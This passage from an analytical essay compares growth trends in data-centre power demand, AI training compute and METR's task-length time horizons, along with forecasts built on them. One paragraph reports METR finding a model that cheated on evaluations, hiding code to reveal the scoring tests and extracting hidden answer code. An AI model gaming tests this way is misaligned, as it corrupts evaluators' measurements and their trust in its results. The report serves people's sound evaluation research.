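In Texas, requests for large new grid connections totalled 41 GW in early 2024 and 99 GW in February 2025, according to Lovins. By August 2026, when the state ordered an audit, the queue had reached about 474 GW, or 5.5 times the highest demand the Texas grid had met by early 2025 (85.5 GW). From February 2025 to August 2026, the queue doubled about every eight months. At that rate, requests in Texas alone would exceed the generating capacity of the United States, about 1,300 GW, in about a year.

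Much of the demand in the utilities' queues is counted more than once. Paraskova (2025), in *U.S. Utilities Put in a No-Win Position by Phantom Data Centers*, describes technology companies that file requests with several utilities for a single project. A developer who applies to four utilities for one 500 MW site adds 2,000 MW to the queues. Each utility may record its own requests correctly, but the total for that site is still four times too high. Like UUNET's figures, the queues measure planned capacity rather than actual use.

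Planners try to allow for this by weighting each request according to how firm it is. Suppose a utility has requests for 10 GW, of which 1 GW has a signed contract, 3 GW is under study and the rest is at the inquiry stage. If the planner counts 90% of the signed load, 30% of the load under study and none of the inquiries, the total is 1.8 GW. Data centres also draw less power than they reserve. If they draw 60%, the forecast falls to 1.1 GW. Counting 60% of the load under study instead of 30% would raise the forecast by half. Utilities have little experience with AI data centres to help them choose this weight.

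In early 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecast a peak of 148 GW in 2030, 73% above the 2023 record. That is growth of about 8% a year, faster than the 7% that utilities planned on before 1973. The increase of 62.5 GW equaled nearly two-thirds of the requests then in the queue, but only 13% of the 474 GW in the later queue. Even 13% of the later queue would therefore be a very large amount of new demand.

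Charging developers for their power requests is a better way to judge those requests than giving them any assumed weight. A 2025 Texas law requires developers of very large sites to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. In Ohio, the utility AEP went further and required new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Its queue fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the projects that left may have been real and found better terms elsewhere, but the developers that stayed had accepted that they would lose money if they overestimated their needs.

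Some forecasts have also started to come down. Electrical Contractor's *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu* reports that the EIA lowered its forecast of demand growth for 2026, mostly because of changes in one region.

### Who pays if the demand does not come

Merchant generators bore much of the loss after 2002, and several went bankrupt. In states where utilities are still regulated monopolies, a utility normally recovers the cost of an approved plant from all its customers over 30 to 40 years. If a plant is built to supply a data centre that closes after five years or never opens, households and other businesses pay most of the remaining cost, unless regulators make the utility's shareholders pay it.

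According to Lovins, the three main American credit rating agencies warned in 2024 that demand could turn out much lower than developers had announced. He recommends that regulators require developers to guarantee their payments and back the guarantee with bonds or insurance. An insurer would then have to price the risk that a data centre fails, which neither the developer nor the utility has much reason to do now.

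Customers can also pay for demand before it arrives. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to be available in a future year. It uses its forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. Auction prices have reached records, and PJM's independent market monitor calls data centres the "primary reason", according to Utility Dive. If the forecast is too high, customers will still have paid the higher price.

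## AI training compute: the 3.4-month doubling of 2018

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. The doubling time, about 103 days, is almost the same as in the 1990s claim about internet traffic.

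The fit used 15 systems, from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind published in late 2017. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it. It counted the operations directly where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations.

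OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's training compute to within a factor of two or three. Compute had risen 300,000-fold in about five years, so even if the first and last estimates were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, refitted the same period with 31 systems and got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4.

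"AI and Compute" warned that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue" and that cost would eventually limit the number of chips. But it said the trend could last several more years, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware and the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions. At tenfold growth a year, $5 million of hardware becomes $500 billion in five years. Even if chips had become twice as cost-effective every two years, one run would still have needed close to $90 billion of hardware.

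### Who used the figure

OpenAI used the trend in its policy work. In a 2019 addendum, it advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive. It had already made that case in testimony to Congress, and had asked the US standards agency, NIST, for dedicated computing clusters.

The day after OpenAI published its estimate, AI Impacts repeated the original figure, a doubling every 3.5 months, in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), with the note "We have not verified their calculations". iTnews told readers to expect the trend to continue in *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. Carey (2018) was more careful in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published two months after OpenAI's post. He called the rate "astoundingly fast" and asked what would follow if experiments kept growing like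 that.

There is little evidence that anyone built data centres because of the 3.4-month figure, which is probably why so little money was lost when the trend failed. The claim about internet traffic, by contrast, had persuaded carriers to lay fibre.

### The projection to GPT-4

*Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table projects the 2018 rate forward to March 2023 from two starting points. The first is AlphaGo Zero, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The second is the fitted trendline, which Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in May 2020.

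| | From AlphaGo Zero | From the trendline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 × 10²³ FLOP, October 2017 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, May 2020 |
| Months to March 2023 | 65 | 34 |
| Doublings at 3.4 months | 19.1 | 10 |
| Growth | about 570,000-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Projected compute | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Compared with GPT-4 | about 5,700 times too high | about 90 times too high |

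The projection is too high by nearly four orders of magnitude if it starts from AlphaGo Zero, and by two if it starts from the trendline. The starting points differ so much because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than the trendline predicted. Applying the fitted growth rate to this latest record would have treated an exceptional run as typical and projected growth from there.

Actual compute grew about 100-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, a doubling every 9.8 months.

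### Why the trend broke

Alex Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the 3.4-month doubling had ended almost as soon as OpenAI described it. He counted about ten doublings in the compute used by the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on trend would have required a run with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

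OpenAI's worked examples show that the early growth came mostly from using more chips. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips (GPUs) for five to six days. Google's researchers used 800 chips for 28 days on a 2016 project called Neural Architecture Search, which took about 5,400 times as much compute. Faster chips account for a factor of 2.7, longer training for a factor of 5, and the larger number of chips for the remaining factor of 400.

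A laboratory that has been using two chips can easily buy 800, but it would need 320,000 to repeat that increase. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips, ten years after Google used 800. Epoch AI tentatively offers a similar explanation. Until about 2018, experiments were small relative to the computing power available to laboratories, and researchers who saw that bigger models worked better could quickly close the gap. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters.

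The biggest early runs were also easy to divide among chips. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 separate small networks, and most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games. A large language model is harder to split, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Lohn and Musser write that each copy of Megatron-Turing took up 280 GPUs. They thought managing the traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to further growth.

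Cost would have stopped the trend in any case. Lohn and Musser calculated that a training run on the trendline would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US annual output by May 2027. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 one model would have needed every GPU in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that point by one year.

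Even so, Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. But by their own figures, training GPT-3 took 600,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, which over seven and a half years is a doubling every 4.8 months.

### The replacement estimates

Once the old rate had failed, forecasters could choose from several new ones. The table projects each from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020) to March 2023.

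| Estimate | Data from | Doubling time | Projected compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 times too high |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 8 × 10²³ | at least 25 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about right |

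Lyzhov was right that the trend had ended, but the pause he measured predicted the next three years less well than the trend before it. Both estimates rested on too little data, about three years for his and about five for OpenAI's.

The best forecast in the table is partly luck, because Sevilla and colleagues would presumably have used the 9.9-month rate for a model like GPT-4. They preferred to treat the largest models as a separate group that began in late 2015, when big companies started spending far more than anyone had before. On that view, OpenAI had mixed two trends that each grew more slowly than the combined trend. The 9.9-month rate was based on 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slowdown might be noise. Their other possible explanations included a global chip shortage, budget limits and unpublished models.

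Their paper also shows that a trend can fit the data closely and still end abruptly. Across seven large models from September 2015 to December 2017, training compute doubled every 3.0 months, with an R² of 0.95 (an R² of 1 would mean that every point lies on the line). No other group in that comparison fitted nearly as well, yet the trend for these seven models ended right after the last data point.

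### Progress during the pause

AI systems kept improving while the largest training runs stopped growing. GPT-3 needed little more compute than AlphaGo Zero, but it could write plausible articles and simple programs, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Developers had moved their compute from games to language.

Reaching a given result also took less compute. Lohn and Musser report that matching AlexNet in 2018 took 1/25 as many operations as in 2012, a halving about every 15 months. Nvidia's newer chips trained models two to three times faster than those of 2017, mostly by calculating with less precise numbers. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained in only a few weeks on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

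Because of these gains, Lohn and Musser expected future progress to rely more on efficiency than on scale, and they advised the US government to put talent ahead of computing power. Fourteen months after their report, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. They were right that the 3.4-month trend was impossible to sustain, but growth resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI estimates that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024.

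### Parameter counts and Chinchilla

Models' parameter counts were growing along with compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and people often used their total as a shorthand for how advanced a model was. According to Sevilla and colleagues, earlier work had found parameter counts doubling every 18 to 24 months across the field, but every 4 to 8 months in language models after a jump between 2016 and 2018. In 2021 some commentators called this a new Moore's law. Lohn and Musser defined GPT-4 as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, or 17.5 trillion.

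In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The compute for a language model is roughly

C = 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues found that for a fixed C the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so the same compute would have been better spent on a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Their own demonstration, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion and had taken about as much compute.

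Under this rule, the best parameter count grows only with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples in a year, the count doubles. Developers therefore had no reason to continue the parameter trend even when they could afford to. The trend broke without any physical shortage, because parameter count had been a poor measure of what developers wanted.

### Four to five times a year

In May 2024 Epoch AI summarised growth in training compute as a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Projecting forward from GPT-3 at those rates gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, a range that includes GPT-4. However, GPT-4 was in the data behind those rates, which weakens the test. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI got 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the largest ones. The choice of outliers also matters, since excluding the two AlphaGo programs raises estimated growth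 among the largest models since 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year.

*Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Spending on each run has grown 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2-fold, so most of the growth has come from spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates slower growth in costs, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1.

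The growth rate also matters to regulators. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 such models by 2025. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the fixed threshold will soon cover ordinary models.

### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

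| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

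Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first. It based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts, because Epoch AI expected chips to use a quarter of the electricity per operation, less precise arithmetic to halve that again, and training to last three times as long.

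The ranges are wide, and the power and chip estimates rely on utilities' and manufacturers' expansion plans. If training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4's level, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. After that, the trend would need more power or chips than Epoch AI's central estimate.

Growth from longer training runs may end earlier. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if they stop lengthening. Developers are unlikely to train one model for more than a year, because better methods arrive in the meantime. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold.

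Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but only for a time. Sales of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power used for the largest run grew fivefold a year, its share of the world total would double every year, just as UUNET's share of internet traffic would have had to keep rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the leading laboratories can still take a larger share, but that within a few years their growth may depend on total chip production. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that after 2027 to 2029 training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than now.

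### GPT-5 and the closed models

Developers can also choose to leave the trend. Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, and another such step would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

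The GPT-4.5 training run was so large that no single cluster could supply enough compute for it, according to OpenAI's chief system architect, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT-4.5*. But an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the further training that teaches a model to reason or carry out tasks. Epoch AI's capability index has risen 14 points a year since such reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 for models without that training.

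One company's smaller model does not end a trend among the five largest models. The largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and its compute is close to what fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would predict. By October 2026, growth of 4 to 5 times a year would have produced a run of 3 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 6 to 13 times as large as Grok 4's.

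Nobody outside the companies can say whether one exists. There seems to be no public FLOP estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 2018 method requires the number of chips, the type of chip, the days of training and the utilisation, and only the first is available, from Huang's figure of 100,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers has, but doesn't break it down by model. Anyone who applies the fivefold rate to the newest closed models is therefore extrapolating, as internet planners were after the public count of backbone traffic stopped in 1995.

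## AI task length: the doubling times measured since 2019

The best-known trend in what AI models can do is the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures this as a time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the method, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

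The chart of this trend was soon widely cited in arguments about AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, and the chart helped build support for slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

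### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has five steps.

1. METR collects self-contained computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program checks each result, so nobody has to judge it.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
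3. It gives an AI model the same instructions and lets it attempt each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
5. It plots each leading model's time horizon on a log scale against its release date, and gets the doubling time from a straight line through the points.

The success curve in the fourth step is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

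Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those horizons imply a β of about 0.6, at which the model would complete about 70% of three-hour tasks, 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because success falls slowly with length, the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the 80% horizon.

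The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. METR's testers started each task without any background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the software would often need less time.

### One table, three doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) released an expanded task set, up from 170 tasks to 228, and recalculated the trend. The table shows the doubling time for three fitting windows and what each implies for Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes.

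| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | 320 minutes after two years, at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, the projections are a little under two weeks, just over six weeks and 40 weeks. The largest is 23 times the smallest, although all three start from the same model, Opus 4.5. METR's 95% range for that model is much narrower, from 170 to 729 minutes.

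The longest window has the most data but includes models such as GPT-2, which could do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. The shortest window is closest to current conditions but contains the fewest models. METR gives no margin of error for the shortest window, but for the window from 2023 it gives a range of 107 to 161 days.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, METR's time horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. This increased the ratio between the two from 16 to 59 and cut the doubling time implied by these two models alone from about 159 days to 109. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better, and METR's revised doubling times are within the old margins of error.

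Most estimates made later in 2026 put the doubling time near four months. Using METR's results file for 26 models up to April 2026, the writer Poleg gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days, or 4.2 months, since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, but METR's own figure in March 2025 was seven months.

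Some projections still use the older rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a doubling time of about seven months and projects that AI systems in 2030 will be 200 times more capable than GPT-5. With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives a factor of more than 10,000.

### The case for a plateau

METR fits an exponential rather than an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds, as Sandberg and colleagues did, that early data cannot determine the ceiling of an S-curve.

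In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the data for 15 leading models and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. They presented the curve as a plausible alternative to METR's trend line, not as a rigorous forecast.

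The fit by Ge and colleagues depends heavily on the newest models because it minimises errors in minutes. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. In minutes, an estimate for GPT-4 that is twice the true figure adds about 30 to the total squared error, while a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the data, adds about 300. The early years therefore have almost no influence, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can follow the last few points closely.

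METR's old estimates for models released around June 2025 were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The ceiling is twice the midpoint level, so it would be about 200 minutes. The paper does not include Opus 4.5, for which METR published an estimate of 289 minutes on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. The margin of error for that estimate was wide enough to allow a true value below 200 minutes.

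Claude Opus 4.6 was a clearer test. METR added it on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, and estimated its task length at about 12 hours. The bottom of the 95% range, 5.3 hours, is well above the 200-minute ceiling. Part of the gap comes from the new task set, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 310 minutes (5.2 hours), slightly below the bottom of the range.

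Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic ability an AI system acquires from data and scale, and the other represents the gains from training it to reason step by step. While several curves are rising, their growth rates add up and the product looks exponential. As each one levels off, total growth slows, and only a new breakthrough can restore it. In their fit, basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

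If task length doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's trend line would reach around six hours in July 2026. If reasoning were then at the midpoint of its growth, the plateau would be at most roughly twice as high, or 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February, and METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, at no less than 16 hours, so the forecast of that specific plateau was also wrong. The underlying argument still stands, because METR's trend line doesn't show where the next breakthrough will come from.

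The new results were also higher than METR's exponential trends predicted. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times in the table give 6 to 9 hours for a model released two and a half months later, and even the 89-day rate gives only about 14 hours by April 2026. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 60.6 hours, contains all three predictions, so it can't show which rate was right.

### Equal multiples and equal difficulty

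METR assumes in its success curve that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption by re-analysing METR's results and estimating the relationship between length and difficulty from the data.

They found it close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

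The correction mostly affects six models from the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's margins of error. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same estimates, so the paper gives little reason to lower the latest figures. Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth as an empirical finding that they "do not challenge" in the paper.

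They also calculated an ability score for each model from its results on every task. The score has no natural unit, but after rescaling it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on these tasks, with hours as a convenient label.

Extrapolation is riskier beyond the longest tasks available, which take people about 30 hours. Time horizons could jump with little real improvement if a two-week project is hardly more difficult for a model than a three-day one, or stall while models keep getting better if it is much more difficult.

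Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so nobody can establish that capability itself is growing exponentially. The other trends have fixed units, since a terabyte of traffic was the same quantity in 2000 as in 1995 and a FLOP is always one operation. The objection invalidates statements like "200 times more capable", but it matters less for a narrower forecast of how long a software task a model will be able to finish in 2027.

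### Why the measure ran out

A time horizon is reliable only if the task set includes plenty of tasks that the model fails. By January 2026 METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because there were few long tasks and the benchmark was nearly saturated.

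When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The page had no time horizons for several recent models, including GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat it as a complete record.

Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard setup. In one case the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests that would score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three values for the model, depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

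Such values can be far apart. Suppose a model passes 6 of 10 attempts at ten-hour tasks but cheats in 3 of those 6. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluators accept the cheating, 30% if they count those attempts as failures, and 43% if they discard them. On a success curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.6, these rates correspond to 50% horizons of about 20 hours, 2.4 hours and 6 hours.

METR (2026) then turned to other kinds of test. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with a new version of the chart. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are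 still improving exponentially, more than four months after Ge and colleagues' model would have levelled off.

The gains were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by using a program to check its answers and rewarding the correct ones, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks can all be checked automatically, so the chart covers the kind of work where progress is probably fastest.

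### Tasks inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, in February 2026 Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing 12-hour tasks on METR's benchmark.

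In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. He estimates that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

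Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and OpenAI's figures are mixed on this point. Fitting a success curve like METR's to the two length bands gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points and most of the horizons lie outside the measured bands.

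METR had warned about the difference in level. Its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it had found that models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but nobody has shown that the gap is constant.

### Forecasts that reach infinity

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, which would make growth superexponential. Their main reasons are that AI systems may speed up AI research, and that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. For example, someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one.

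If the next doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. At 5% this takes 80 months, and at 2% it takes 200. After one year, though, the horizon in the 10% case would be only about 30% longer than if the doubling time had stayed at four months. The top of METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 is 11 times the bottom, so a forecaster could not tell these two trends apart.

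METR found that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a set date. Doubling times have been shorter in recent windows, which suggests a hyperbola but could also result from a single switch from a slower growth rate to a faster one.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published the best-known superexponential forecast in its scenario *AI 2027*. In a forum reply to tdo (2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a reader pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. By METR's data, the best model at the end of the year had a horizon of about an hour. Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later, according to Naam, so this part of the forecast came true months late. But the scenario also had models completing tasks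 several months long by late 2026, and no published measurement comes close to that.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for a sudden jump in 2025, to a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. He acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this had not happened. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and he estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year.

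The strongest evidence for a shrinking doubling time comes from METR's review of internal Anthropic data, reported in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and said that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

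METR was cautious about the result. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. Superexponential growth would also require the pace to keep rising, not just to double once.

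The classic superexponential forecast concerned people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in the journal *Science* that fitted some two thousand years of population estimates:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the world's population and t is the year. The population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until 2026.87 (Friday 13 November 2026) halves, and it becomes infinite on that date. The proposed explanation was that larger populations cooperate better against nature, so growth leads to faster growth.

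| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

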